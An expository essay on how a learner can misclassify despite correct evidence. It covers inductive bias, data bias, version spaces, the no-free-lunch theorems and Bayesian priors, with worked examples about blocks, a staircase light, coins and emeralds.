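# How a learner can misclassify on correct evidence: inductive bias and bias in data

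## What counts as correct evidence, and what "bias" means

In machine learning, inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to generalize from its examples in one way rather than another. The idea applies to people as much as to programs, and it explains how someone can hear only true statements about a class and still put the wrong things in it.

*Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and DesJardins, 1995) gives the example of a learner that has to find out which blocks are stable on a table. It sees a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. Both observations are correct, but the learner hasn't been told that stability depends on shape. If it prefers size and colour to shape, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. It would then wrongly classify a small blue sphere as stable. A learner that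 considered only shape would have classified the sphere correctly after seeing the same two blocks.

Each block is an instance, a single thing to classify, described to the learner by its size, colour and shape. Its label says whether it is stable. A concept is a class of things, which learning theory treats as the set of all instances that belong to it. Generalization is using the labelled instances to classify the rest. If each feature takes two values, there are eight possible blocks and 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of blocks, any of which could be the concept "stable block". The two labels rule out 192 of these and leave 64. The hypothesis space is the set of concepts that the learner can express. It may contain all 256, but for a learner that can describe blocks only by size and colour, it contains just 16.

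A learner needs something other than the labels to choose among the remaining concepts. Tom Mitchell called this "bias" in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) and argued that a learner without it could not get beyond its examples. By his definition, which Gordon and DesJardins quote, a bias is any ground for preferring one generalization to another, apart from the requirement that it fit the examples exactly. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) lists some of the biases he had in mind, including factual knowledge of the domain, a preference for simplicity, and analogy with earlier lessons. None of these seems to be a fault. Babies also seem to have biases towards tracking objects and inferring causes, according to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025).

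In 1982 Utgoff and Mitchell, in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, defined bias more broadly as "anything which influences how the concept learner draws inductive inferences" from the training instances. This definition counts insisting on a perfect fit to the examples as a bias, whereas Mitchell's narrower one excludes only agreement with the examples. Not all learners insist on a perfect fit, and Turney writes in *How to Shift Bias* (1996) that it is common to build ones that prefer simpler concepts even where those fit the training data worse. Mitchell's definition better suits a question about errors on correct evidence, because it separates what the examples contribute from what the learner adds.

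Utgoff and Mitchell also call a bias appropriate to the extent that it produces correct inferences. An inductive bias is therefore inappropriate when it leads to wrong classifications in the case at hand, though it may work well elsewhere. For example, preferring colour to shape helps a learner identify ripe tomatoes but not stable blocks. Having a bias does not by itself ensure correct classifications. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* points out that at least one of the generalizations that fit the examples gets every new instance wrong, and that a learner could be biased towards that one.

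### Exclusive and preferential bias

A bias can rule concepts out or rank them, a distinction Turney credits to a 1986 paper by Rendell. An exclusive bias leaves some concepts out of the hypothesis space. For example, a mushroom picker might be able to describe mushrooms only by colour. If the poisonous kind differs only in its gills, she can't learn the right concept from any number of correctly named mushrooms.

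A learner with a preferential bias can learn any concept, but finds some harder to learn than others. Suppose a commuter assumes that her bus runs every weekday, when it runs only on weekdays in term time. She can consider the correct rule, but it takes several mornings without a bus before she gives up the simpler one, and until then she misclassifies weekdays outside term time. Turney measures the strength of such a bias by the number of examples needed to overcome it. Turney's *Bias and the Quantification of Stability* gives a finer scale, adapted from work by Cullen Schaffer. The experimenter mixes labels so that they support two rival concepts equally. A learner that still favours one concept has a bias, and the bias is stronger the further the mix must shift towards the other concept before the learner switches.

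The block learner's bias was preferential because it could use shape but ranked it last. If it sees a small red cube that stays put, no concept built from size and colour alone fits the examples any longer, so it has to use shape. If shape were removed from its vocabulary, the bias would be exclusive, and the same cube would leave the learner with no concept that fits.

Other authors use different names for much the same distinction. Dietterich and Kong, in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*, distinguish absolute from relative bias. Gordon and DesJardins separate representational bias, which fixes the language for stating hypotheses, from procedural bias, which fixes the order of search. Turney notes that their terms describe the learner's design, whereas "exclusive" and "preferential" describe its behavior. *Deep Learning is Not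 So Mysterious or Different* (2025) contrasts "restriction biases" with "soft inductive biases" and argues for a large, flexible hypothesis space with preferences among the hypotheses in it.

Not everyone accepts that the distinction between hard and soft constraints is worth drawing. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) answers two critics, Rawski and Heinz, who object that every learner has a hard limit because its hypothesis class is fixed and computable. The paper accepts this as trivially true, but replies that in large neural networks the hard limits do less to determine the inductive bias than the soft constraints within those limits. If that is right, such a network could usually have expressed the truth, and a wrong generalization has to be explained mostly by how the network ranks the hypotheses it can express.

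### Three grades of correct evidence

"Correct evidence" can mean evidence that is accurate, representative or complete, and whether a learner trained on it can still misclassify depends on which is meant. Evidence is accurate when every label is right. It is representative when it is accurate and its examples are drawn in the same way as the cases the learner will have to judge. It is complete when it includes every possible instance, correctly labelled.

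Correct labels alone do not ensure that a program will classify new cases well. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, describe a collection of images in which every snowmobile stands in snow. Even if all the labels are right, a program trained on these images may learn to treat snow as a sign of snowmobiles and then misclassify a snowmobile parked indoors. They also report a comparison of six common image collections, in which performance fell on average to less than half when a program was tested on a different collection from the one it had trained on.

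Whether examples are representative depends on the cases to come, so evidence can stop being representative without changing. Turney retells the story of the philosopher who defined "person" as "featherless biped". The definition fitted his experience well until a pupil plucked a chicken and brought it to him. His observations were all true, and they had been a fair guide to the bipeds he was likely to meet before the pupil introduced a new kind.

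A fair draw can also mislead. Suppose a box holds all eight kinds of block in equal numbers, the learner draws two without looking, and the later cases come from the same box. The evidence is representative, but the two blocks can still be a blue cube and a red sphere, so that colour and shape happen to go together. More draws would help in this case.

Some errors, though, recur from sample to sample. In a simulation, Dietterich and Kong used a slanted line to divide a square into two classes. They drew 200 training sets of 200 correctly labelled points each, spread evenly at random over the square, and trained C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on each set. Each split in such a tree tests one feature, so the tree can cut the square only parallel to its sides and has to approximate the slanted line with steps. On average, a tree misclassified 536 of 22,801 test points. At 297 of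 the test points the error was systematic, meaning that a tree was more likely to be wrong there than right. These errors occurred even though the training examples were accurate and representative by construction.

A learner that simply stores the labels makes no errors when the evidence is complete, because there is nothing left to generalize, but a learner with an exclusive bias still can. Suppose the block learner that lacks the feature "shape" is given all eight blocks with their true labels. It has to assign the same label to the cube and the sphere of each size and colour, so it gets one of every such pair wrong, four blocks out of eight. Utgoff and Mitchell argue that if the trainer's labels are right and no concept the learner can express agrees with them, this proves the bias is inappropriate. In their example, a method of integration works for odd powers of cosine. A learner with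 no term for "odd integer" is shown that the method succeeds on the fifth and seventh powers and fails on another, but it has no description that covers the first two without the third. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) gives a counterpart for numerical prediction, in which a model that can draw only straight lines cannot fit the curve y = x², however much data it has.

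A preferential bias can have the same effect if it is strong enough to override the labels. Turney's 1996 model has only 32 possible cases, and the learner hears the class of every one. It also has an inborn guess about each. Where guess and teaching disagree, it follows the guess with probability *s* and the teaching with probability 1 − *s*. Turney lets the teacher err with a small probability *p*. On a case where the inborn guess is wrong, the learner's chance of error then works out as

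(1 − *s*)*p* + *s*.

When *p* is zero, every label is correct, and any remaining error comes from *s*. A learner with *s* = 1 misclassifies the case every time, even though it was given the correct label.

Real labels contain mistakes, so a learner that can overrule its labels benefits from having good instincts. With 1 per cent of labels flipped in both training and test, a learner in this model that relies wholly on its teaching gets a perfect test score with probability 0.53, compared with 0.72 for one that relies wholly on correct instincts. But when the label is right and the instinct is wrong, overruling the label causes an error.

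### Four uses of one word

So far "bias" has meant inductive bias, which Bridewell and colleagues describe as a property of the learning algorithm. Data bias is a systematic mismatch between the examples and the cases the learner must judge, and it can come from selection, wrong labels or poor measurement. In the course notes *Biases*, Wong (2022) describes it as a gap between the distribution of the training data and the distribution the model is meant to capture. The snowmobile pictures have a data bias, but the two blocks need not have one.

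Statistical bias is the difference between the average of an estimator's results θ̂ over many samples and the true value θ, or E[θ̂] − θ. Dietterich and Kong illustrate it with a learner that fits straight lines to a sine wave. However many samples its results are averaged over, the average still misses the curve at every bump. Statistical bias is a kind of error, while inductive bias is a possible cause of error, and a learner can have a lot of either without the other. In Turney's model, a learner with *s* = 1 and correct inborn guesses has the strongest possible inductive bias and zero statistical bias.

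Psychologists use the term "cognitive bias" for a systematic tendency to err in human judgement, such as confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) distinguishes behavioural biases like this one from inductive biases such as a preference for simplicity, which people also have, and *Why we need biased AI* (2022) also keeps the two separate. The division into four is not the only one in use. NIST, the American standards institute, sorts bias in AI into systemic, statistical and human bias, focusing on how each contributes to harm. People disagree about whether an inappropriate inductive bias is also a bias in the sense used to fault someone's reasoning.

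### What each kind of inquiry can settle

A mathematical proof covers every learner that fits its description, including those nobody has built, but only under the theorem's assumptions. Gordon and DesJardins make this point about the "no free lunch" theorems, by which no learner beats another on average when all possible problems count equally. These theorems leave open whether one learner does better on the problems that actually come up.

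Experimenters can set the truth in advance, so they know the labels are right, and then change the learner while keeping the data the same. The experiments in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) do this with activation functions, the formulas that shape the output of each unit in a neural network. They show that the usual bias towards simple solutions is not the best one for some real tasks. There is currently little substitute for such experiments on neural networks because, according to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), researchers still lack the descriptors to compare architectures precisely in any other way.

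Such errors in deployed systems affect people, but the cases often don't show why the errors occurred. When a passport robot in New Zealand rejected an Asian man's photograph because his eyes were supposedly closed, Hellström and colleagues could only suggest that the training pictures might have included too few Asian faces. Bridewell and colleagues note that finding out whether sampling is to blame requires the training data, or at least meaningful statistics about it.

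Conceptual analysis can catch an argument that depends on an ambiguous word, though it adds no new observations. Bridewell and colleagues give an example built from two slogans they find common among AI researchers, "People Are Algorithms" and "Algorithms Cannot Be Biased". Together these entail the absurd conclusion that people cannot be biased. The absurdity disappears once we specify which kind of bias and which algorithms the second slogan is about. It then means that general learning algorithms have no societal bias before they are given any data.

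## Proofs about what a learner can express

Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without bias can't generalize. Such a learner can express every set of instances as a concept, so its hypothesis space always contains the correct one, but it has no preference among the concepts that fit its examples.

### A learner without bias

The argument uses the version space, the set of expressible concepts that are consistent with all the examples seen so far. Each new label removes the concepts that conflict with it. A cautious learner classifies a new instance only when all the remaining concepts give it the same label, while a bolder one uses the majority label.

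For any instance *x* that the learner hasn't seen, every concept that excludes *x* has a counterpart that differs only in including it. None of the examples is about *x*, so if one of these two concepts fits the examples, the other does too. The version space therefore consists of such pairs, and exactly half of its concepts include *x*. Neither the cautious learner, which needs all the concepts to agree, nor the bolder one, which needs a majority, can classify *x*. Both can only repeat the labels they already know, however many examples they have had.

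If the block learner from earlier could express all 256 sets of blocks and preferred none, it would have 64 concepts left after seeing the blue cube and the red sphere. Of these, 32 include the small blue sphere among the stable blocks and 32 don't. Even after seeing seven of the eight blocks, the learner would have two concepts left, and they would differ on the eighth.

A learner with a restricted language can do better. Mitchell considered instances with five yes/no features, which gives 2⁵ = 32 instances and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, sets of instances. If the learner can express only conjunctions, each concept requires some features to be present and others to be absent, and ignores the rest. Each feature has three options, so there are 3⁵ = 243 conjunctions. They describe about one in 18 million of the sets, though Mitchell gives the rounder figure of one in 10⁷.

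Now suppose this learner is told that the concept includes 11111, which has all five features, and 11100, which has only the first three. A conjunction that accepts both must ignore the fourth and fifth features and cannot require any of the first three to be absent. Only eight of the 243 conjunctions meet these conditions, and all eight accept 11110 and 11101, which the learner has never seen. A learner without bias would still have 2³⁰ concepts to choose from after the same two examples, and half of them would reject 11110.

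But the learner can now express almost none of the possible concepts. A conjunction that ignores *k* features accepts exactly 2ᵏ instances, so the learner can't express any concept with three, five or six members. As with any exclusive bias, more examples don't help, because they only remove concepts from the version space.

Riddle (1998), in lecture notes on concept learning, defines a learner's inductive bias as a minimal set of assumptions that, together with the examples, imply its classifications. For a learner that answers only when all the concepts in its version space agree, the assumption is that the target concept is in the hypothesis space. If that is true and the labels are correct, the target is in the version space, so any answer the concepts all agree on must be correct. Such a learner can therefore make a mistake on correct labels only if its hypothesis space leaves out the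 target.

### A light with two switches

A staircase light has one switch at the bottom and one at the top, and it is on when exactly one of them is up. Each of the four possible settings can be written as two digits, bottom switch first, with 1 for up and 0 for down. A learner that can express only conjunctions has to work out when the light is on. It sees three correctly labelled settings: 01 is on, 11 is off and 00 is off.

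With two features there are 3² = 9 conjunctions. (Some authors add a tenth concept, "never on", but the first label would rule it out.)

| Conjunction | Settings it counts as "on" | First label that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| No condition (always on) | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 11 off |
| Bottom up | 10, 11 | 01 on |
| Bottom down | 00, 01 | 00 off |
| Top up | 01, 11 | 11 off |
| Top down | 00, 10 | 01 on |
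| Both up | 11 | 01 on |
| Bottom up, top down | 10 | 01 on |
| Bottom down, top up | 01 | none |
| Both down | 00 | 01 on |

Only one conjunction is left, and it classifies the light as off at 10. This is wrong, but the learner has no sign of the error because no other concept remains in the version space. A learner without bias would have two concepts left after the same three labels, one that includes 10 and one that doesn't, so it could not classify 10. The restriction that allows the first learner to generalize also causes it to misclassify 10 instead of leaving it undecided.

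The learner could have gone wrong even sooner. If the first two examples had been 01 on and 10 on, only "always on" would have fitted both, and it would have been wrong about 00 and 11.

Suppose the learner is given a fourth label, which shows that the light is on at 10. All four settings are now labeled, and no conjunction fits them. A learner that requires consistency is left with an empty version space and can detect that something is wrong. A learner that must give an answer has to choose a conjunction that conflicts with at least one label. Its best choices are to count only 01 as "on" or only 10, and either gets one setting wrong. Choosing "both up" or "both down" would get three wrong.

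### Detecting a bad language and extending it

Utgoff and Mitchell take an empty version space as proof of an inappropriate bias, provided that the labels are right. Wrong labels can also empty a version space. Suppose a differently wired light is on only at 01, but a trainer misreads the switches and says that it is also on at 10. The learner gets the same four labels as before, and its version space is again empty, although its language can express the truth. If labels can be wrong, an empty version space shows only that the language or the labels are at fault.

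The test can also fail to detect a bad language. After three labels, the staircase learner was wrong about 10, yet one conjunction still fitted all three. Had the examples come in the order 01, 10, 11, no conjunction would have fitted the first three labels. How soon the test detects the problem depends on which examples the learner receives, and they may never reveal it.

Utgoff and Mitchell propose that a learner add new descriptions to its language once it has found the language inadequate. They call a procedure that recommends such additions a knowledge source, and they describe two types. In their integration example, the successes were the fifth and seventh powers of cosine.

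A "syntactic" source combines descriptions that the learner already has, to produce new ones such as "the fifth or seventh power" or "any whole-number power except the one that failed". An "analytic" source uses the reason the method worked. The method splits off one cosine, rewrites the remaining power of cosine using cos² *x* = 1 − sin² *x*, and substitutes *u* for sin *x*, which produces a polynomial that the learner knows how to integrate. Working backwards from the polynomial, the source determines which powers *c* allow every step. Since (*c* − 1)/2 has to be a whole number, *c* must be odd, and this adds the term "odd integer", which the language didn't have before.

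All three recommendations fit the examples, but they disagree about other cases. "Fifth or seventh" excludes the ninth power while the other two include it, and "any but the one that failed" includes the tenth power while "odd" excludes it. The examples can't settle which to adopt, so the learner needs another basis for choosing, which Mitchell called a bias. Utgoff and Mitchell suggest weighing how reliable each source is, whether the sources agree, and how strong a justification each one gives. They prefer "odd" to "fifth or seventh" here because the analysis shows that the method works for every odd power and "odd" covers more cases. That is a good reason, but it comes from knowledge of integration rather than from the examples.

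The learner can't avoid the choice by accepting every combination of descriptions. If it can join any descriptions with "or", it can always fit its positive examples by listing them one by one, so, as Utgoff and Mitchell note, a source of this type always has at least one recommendation. But a language with unlimited use of "or" can express every set of instances, and unless the learner prefers some of these sets to others, it is in the same position as a learner without bias.

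A learner also has to choose how widely to apply a new term. Utgoff and Mitchell point out that it could add "fifth or seventh power of cosine" as a single description, or it could add "five or seven" as a new kind of exponent, which it could then use with other functions too. The same choice arises with the staircase light. "Exactly one switch is up" and "an odd number of switches are up" describe the same settings when there are two switches. If an electrician adds a third switch, wired so that moving any switch changes the light, the light will be on when all three are up. A learner that had added "exactly one" would wrongly predict that the light is off.

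Utgoff and Mitchell expected that the recommendations "will often be incorrect". They suggested that the learner be ready to withdraw new terms, and that it ask the trainer about a case on which the candidates differ. For example, asking whether the method works for the tenth power would decide between "odd" and "any but the one that failed". They found relying on analysis alone generally too difficult and concluded that learners would still need induction.

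Gordon and DesJardins describe this kind of revision as a search through possible biases. Such a search needs meta-biases, their term for the limits on which biases to consider and the order in which to consider them. They remark that a system that shifts its bias "is itself just another bias". We could treat the original language, the rules for extending it and the order of trying extensions as one large learner, which takes in examples and outputs classifications like any other. Any limit that applies to all learners would then apply to this one too.

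### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved such a limit in the 1990s, in the no-free-lunch theorems. These theorems cover learners with any preferences, whereas Mitchell's argument was about a learner with none. A learning algorithm here is any rule that takes a set of labelled examples and classifies every instance.

The simplest version can be proved by counting. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes/no features, but the eight blocks also work. If a learner has seen six of the blocks, there are four ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both in one case, about one in two cases, and about neither in the remaining case. Its error on these two blocks, averaged over the four cases, is therefore 1/2, and the same is true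 of every other algorithm.

The full theorem allows labels to be partly a matter of chance. Let *D* be the process that produces instances and their labels, and let *pₓ* be the probability that instance *x* gets the label "yes". A learning algorithm *A* receives a sample *S* of *n* labelled instances from *D*. Its error, *L*, is the probability that it misclassifies a new instance from *D* that was not in the sample. The theorem then takes an average over all possible targets, by letting each *pₓ* vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For every way of drawing the instances and every algorithm *A*,

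E[*L*(*A*(*S*))] = 1/2,

where the expectation E covers both the possible targets and the possible samples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state it for a finite or countable set of instances, with yes/no labels and every mistake counting equally. Leaving out instances from the sample matters, because a learner that memorized them could otherwise gain an advantage on them.

The proof uses the same pairing as Mitchell's argument. For any unseen instance and any prediction about it, the targets that make the prediction right have the same total weight as those that make it wrong. The staircase learner predicted "off" for 10 after three labels. Two targets were still possible, and the prediction was right for one and wrong for the other. A learner that predicted "on" would have had the same average accuracy.

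In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) concluded that for any two algorithms, "as many" targets favour one as the other, in this weighted sense. One of his examples compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation is a standard way of choosing among learning algorithms, which tests each on labelled examples held back from its training and chooses the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation chooses the one that does worst. Averaged over all targets, the two methods do equally well.

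### The objection to averaging over all targets

The main objection is that the uniform average already assumes that nobody can learn anything. It gives all targets equal weight, which makes the label of an unseen instance independent of every label the learner has seen. If a learner has seen all four cubes stay put and three of the four spheres roll away, the last sphere is still as likely to be stable as not. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, who describe this as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". It isn't surprising that all learning methods are equally good in such a universe.

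Wolpert replied in the 1990s that anyone who prefers a non-uniform weighting has to justify it, since other weightings could favour any algorithm. He also averaged over all possible weightings and found that the algorithms again came out equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this repeats the assumption one level up, by treating all weightings as equal, and that Wolpert has to justify the uniform weighting as much as anyone else has to justify theirs. They seem right, because not knowing which targets are likely is no reason to believe that they are all equally likely.

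More recently, Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denied that the theorems recommend a uniform distribution at all. He uses it as a tool, and puts more weight on a formula for how well a learner generalizes. In this formula, the probability of getting an error of size *c* after seeing data *d* is a sum, over all targets *f* and hypotheses *h*, of the product

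P(*h* | *d*) × P(*f* | *d*) × M(*f*, *h*).

P(*h* | *d*) is the probability that the learner settles on *h*, and it depends only on the learner. P(*f* | *d*) is the probability that *f* is the true target given the data, and it doesn't depend on the learner. M relates each hypothesis to each target by how much error results. Success therefore depends on how well the learner's choices align with the likely targets. Wolpert adds that knowing the real world isn't uniform doesn't, by itself, show which algorithm to use. This is a fair point, even given the objection to averaging.

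Another version of the theorem requires no assumption about which targets are likely. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it, every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. They cite a version from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. If the sample has at most half as many examples as there are possible instances, then for every learner there is a target on which its expected error is at least 1/4, while another learner makes no errors.

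The proof averages over all targets but doesn't assume that the world is like that average. Suppose there are 2*n* equally likely instances, and the learner gets *n* correctly labelled draws. At least half the instances remain unseen. Averaged over all targets, the learner gets half of the unseen instances wrong, so its average error over all instances is at least 1/4. There must therefore be at least one target for which the learner's error is that high. Another learner that always outputs that target would make no mistakes on it.

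This is the result that bears most directly on errors from correct evidence, because it shows that even when the evidence is accurate and representative, no learner avoids such errors for every target. But the theorem doesn't show whether a given learner will ever encounter one of the targets on which it fails, or how common those targets are. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf conclude in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) that learning is possible only if we exclude artificial cases, but someone still has to decide which cases to exclude.

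### Justifying a method relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the theorems seem to undermine all learning methods only because they treat every method as a function of the data alone. Many standard methods also need the user to supply a model, which is a set of hypotheses. One of the simplest is empirical risk minimization, which picks a hypothesis from that set that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. Most of the method's bias comes from the user's choice of the set.

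A method like this can have a justification relative to whatever model the user chooses. If the model is a finite set *F* of hypotheses and the sample contains *n* independent draws from the same source as the later cases, then on average the method's error exceeds that of the best hypothesis in *F* by at most

√(ln |*F*| / 2*n*),

where |*F*| is the number of hypotheses. The bound holds for every target.

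For the staircase, suppose the four settings are equally common and the model consists of the nine conjunctions. The best conjunction gets one setting in four wrong, so no method that uses this model can have an error below 25 per cent. With 10,000 correctly labelled draws, the formula adds only about one percentage point, so empirical risk minimization has an expected error between 25 and about 26 per cent. The opposite method, which uses the same model but picks the hypothesis with the most mistakes on the sample, does almost as badly as the worst conjunction, with an expected error of at least 74 per cent.

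The bound also depends on the size of the model. With 20 yes/no features there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, and after 10,000 examples the bound is about 3 percentage points. If the model contained every possible set of instances, the bound would be about 600 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. This illustrates Mitchell's point, since conjunctions get a useful guarantee because the model leaves so much out.

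Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this guarantee and the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which the two opposite methods do equally well on average, can both be true. When the guarantee is tight and there are many more instances than examples, the uniform average makes nearly every hypothesis in a model about as good as guessing. The best hypothesis is then hardly better than the worst, so it matters little which one a method finds. In the staircase example, the best conjunction is much better than the worst, so the choice of method matters a great deal.

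Wolpert objects that guarantees of this kind assume a fixed target and average over the samples a learner might have received, whereas an actual learner has one sample and doesn't know the target. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, accepts part of this criticism. He says that we can use the guarantees to establish in advance that a method is reliable, but that strictly they don't apply to the particular hypothesis it has picked. Bayesian methods do evaluate hypotheses using the sample in hand, but they too depend on the user's input, which includes prior probabilities for the hypotheses.

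A justification relative to a model also leaves the model to be justified. The staircase learner could not have discovered from a guarantee of this type that conjunctions were the wrong language, because the bound compares its hypothesis only with other conjunctions. Learning theorists call the error of the best hypothesis in the model the approximation error. Once a user has chosen a model, the method and the model together form an algorithm that works from data alone, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it in full. To justify the model, we would probably point to earlier experience, and then to whatever justified our conclusions from that. They think this soon leads out of machine learning and back to David Hume's problem of how anyone can justify inferring what they haven't observed from what they have.

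Sterkenburg thinks we can make progress without solving Hume's problem. An inquiry always starts from beliefs that nobody involved seriously doubts, and it is useful to know which methods make the best use of them. For example, an electrician who knows how staircase lights work would not limit a learner to conjunctions. The approach fits less well when people don't base their choice of model on such beliefs. Sterkenburg admits that in deep learning, which uses large neural networks, practitioners often try one design after another without understanding the biases of each.

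Neural networks pose a further difficulty because method and model are hard to separate. Many settings of a large network's weights fit the training examples perfectly, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the usual training procedure tends to find ones that are simple in certain respects. Much of the bias then comes from the method rather than from a model the user has chosen.

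## Proofs about learners that prefer some hypotheses

A learner that can represent the true hypothesis may still rank a false one above it. Whether correct evidence changes this ranking depends on how strongly the learner prefers the false hypothesis and whether the evidence favours either hypothesis. Probability theory makes both factors precise by treating the preference as a prior, the probability that a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence.

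### Overcoming a prior

Bayes' rule determines how these probabilities should change as evidence comes in. For two rival hypotheses, A and B, it has a simple form:

odds on A after the evidence = odds on A before × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under A than under B.

Suppose a friend tosses a two-headed coin. A player who sees only the results starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the coin is normal. Each head is twice as likely if the coin is two-headed. After nine heads, she still favours a normal coin by about 2 to 1. The tenth head brings the combined likelihood ratio to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, just enough for her to favour a two-headed coin. After ten more, her odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the coin is two-headed.

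If she had started at a million to one, 20 heads would have been enough. In general, it takes about log *K* / log *r* observations, each with a likelihood ratio of *r*, to overcome prior odds of *K* to 1. Turney measures the strength of a preference in examples, and by that measure a preference a thousand times more lopsided is only twice as strong here.

A more general result covers any list of hypotheses, even an infinite one. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a learner that gives every hypothesis on its list a positive weight and predicts with the weighted average of the probabilities the hypotheses assign. If one of the hypotheses is true, the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

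We can also work out how much a bad preference can cost. Let *w* be the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and let μ(*x*) be the probability that this hypothesis gives to all the observations so far. The learner's own probability for those observations, ξ(*x*), is a weighted sum that includes the term *w*μ(*x*), so

ξ(*x*) ≥ *w*μ(*x*).

Sterkenburg uses this inequality to limit the learner's total loss, but it also limits the number of misclassifications. If the true hypothesis fixes every label, it gives the correct labels a probability of 1, so ξ(*x*) can never fall below *w*. Whenever the learner picks the wrong label, it must have given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so ξ(*x*) falls by at least half. A learner that starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the true hypothesis has *w* = 1/1,001, so ξ(*x*) can halve nine times without falling below *w*, but not ten. The learner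 therefore makes at most nine mistakes, however many instances it classifies and in whatever order.

This limit applies only if the true hypothesis is on the list and the learner sees the right label after each guess. A learner that has to classify a thousand instances before getting any feedback could get all of them wrong.

### Preferences that evidence cannot reverse

Evidence can't raise the probability of a hypothesis with a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. An exclusive bias works this way. If the player had ruled out two-headed coins completely, a million heads in a row would not have changed her mind.

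A learner can sometimes learn the truth even if she gave it a prior of zero. Suppose she thinks that a coin's chance of heads could be any number between 0 and 1, and spreads her prior evenly over that range. Each exact number, including the true one, then has a prior of zero. She can still learn it because every interval around it has some probability, and her belief gathers in smaller and smaller intervals around the true value. She could not learn it if she gave zero probability to a whole interval around it.

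A learner can also allow for every possible outcome and still learn nothing from experience. In *Inductive Bias*, Yudkowsky imagines someone drawing three red balls from an urn of ten, without putting them back. A learner who knows that the urn started with five red and five white balls gives the next ball a 2/7 chance of being red. Another learner, who thinks each ball was made red with some fixed but unknown probability between 0 and 1, gives it a 4/5 chance. Both started at 1/2 and saw the same three balls, but the first lowered its estimate and the second raised it.

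A third learner believes that a monkey filled the urn, choosing red each time with a probability of 1/4. She gives the next ball a 1/4 chance of being red no matter how many red balls she has seen. She considers every mixture of colours possible, but because she allows only this account of how the balls got there, she can't learn about the other balls from the ones she has seen. The uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorem likewise makes seen labels uninformative about unseen ones.

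Even a learner who gives no hypothesis a prior of zero may have a preference that the evidence doesn't change. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in the 1950s. Something is "grue" if someone examines it before the year 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give the same probability to everything anyone will observe before 2100, so the likelihood ratio is 1 until then. A learner who starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of "grue" will still be at 1,000 to 1 after a million correctly described emeralds, and she will expect the first new emerald examined in 2100 to be blue.

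Goodman pointed out that the simplicity of a definition depends on the language we start with. "Grue" seems suspect to us because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need to mention the date to define "green".

An emerald first examined in 2100 would settle this dispute, but there are similar hypotheses with later dates. Suppose the learner gives "always green" a weight of 1/1,001 and spreads the rest over all the years in which the colour might change. Each year without a change eliminates one hypothesis. Since the weights add up to 1, the total weight of the later dates shrinks towards zero, and the learner eventually favours "always green". At any given time, though, some hypotheses about later dates remain, and the learner can choose between them and "always green" only by her prior.

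### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A misspecified learner can't settle on the truth, because the truth isn't in its hypothesis space. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner's belief instead ends up within a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, the prior and the actual source of the data. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that belief gathers around the available hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

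For a true distribution *P* and a hypothesis *Q*, this divergence is

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *x*. It is the average, over data that really come from *P*, of the logarithm of how much more probable *P* makes each outcome than *Q* does. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. A hypothesis does especially badly on this measure if it treats something that happens often as very rare.

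Suppose a coin lands heads 55 per cent of the time. A gambler believes that it came from a factory that makes only two kinds, one with a 45 per cent chance of heads and one with a 95 per cent chance. She thinks both kinds equally likely and watches 20 tosses, which give 11 heads and 9 tails. Each head favours the 95 per cent coin by a factor of 0.95/0.45, or about 2.1, but each tail favours the 45 per cent coin by a factor of 0.55/0.05, or 11. The odds on the 45 per cent coin are now

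(0.45/0.95)¹¹ × (0.55/0.05)⁹ ≈ 635,000 to 1.

The gambler is almost certain that the coin favours tails, although it favours heads and she has just seen more heads than tails. Every toss was reported correctly, and the sample had exactly the right proportion of heads.

More tosses make things worse. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is about 0.02 for the 45 per cent hypothesis and 0.69 for the 95 per cent one, so the odds on the 45 per cent hypothesis nearly double with each toss, on average. If the gambler then bets on tails every time, she will lose 55 per cent of her bets. She would have done better with the 95 per cent hypothesis, which is further from the truth but predicts heads. So the hypothesis with the smallest divergence isn't always the best one for classification.

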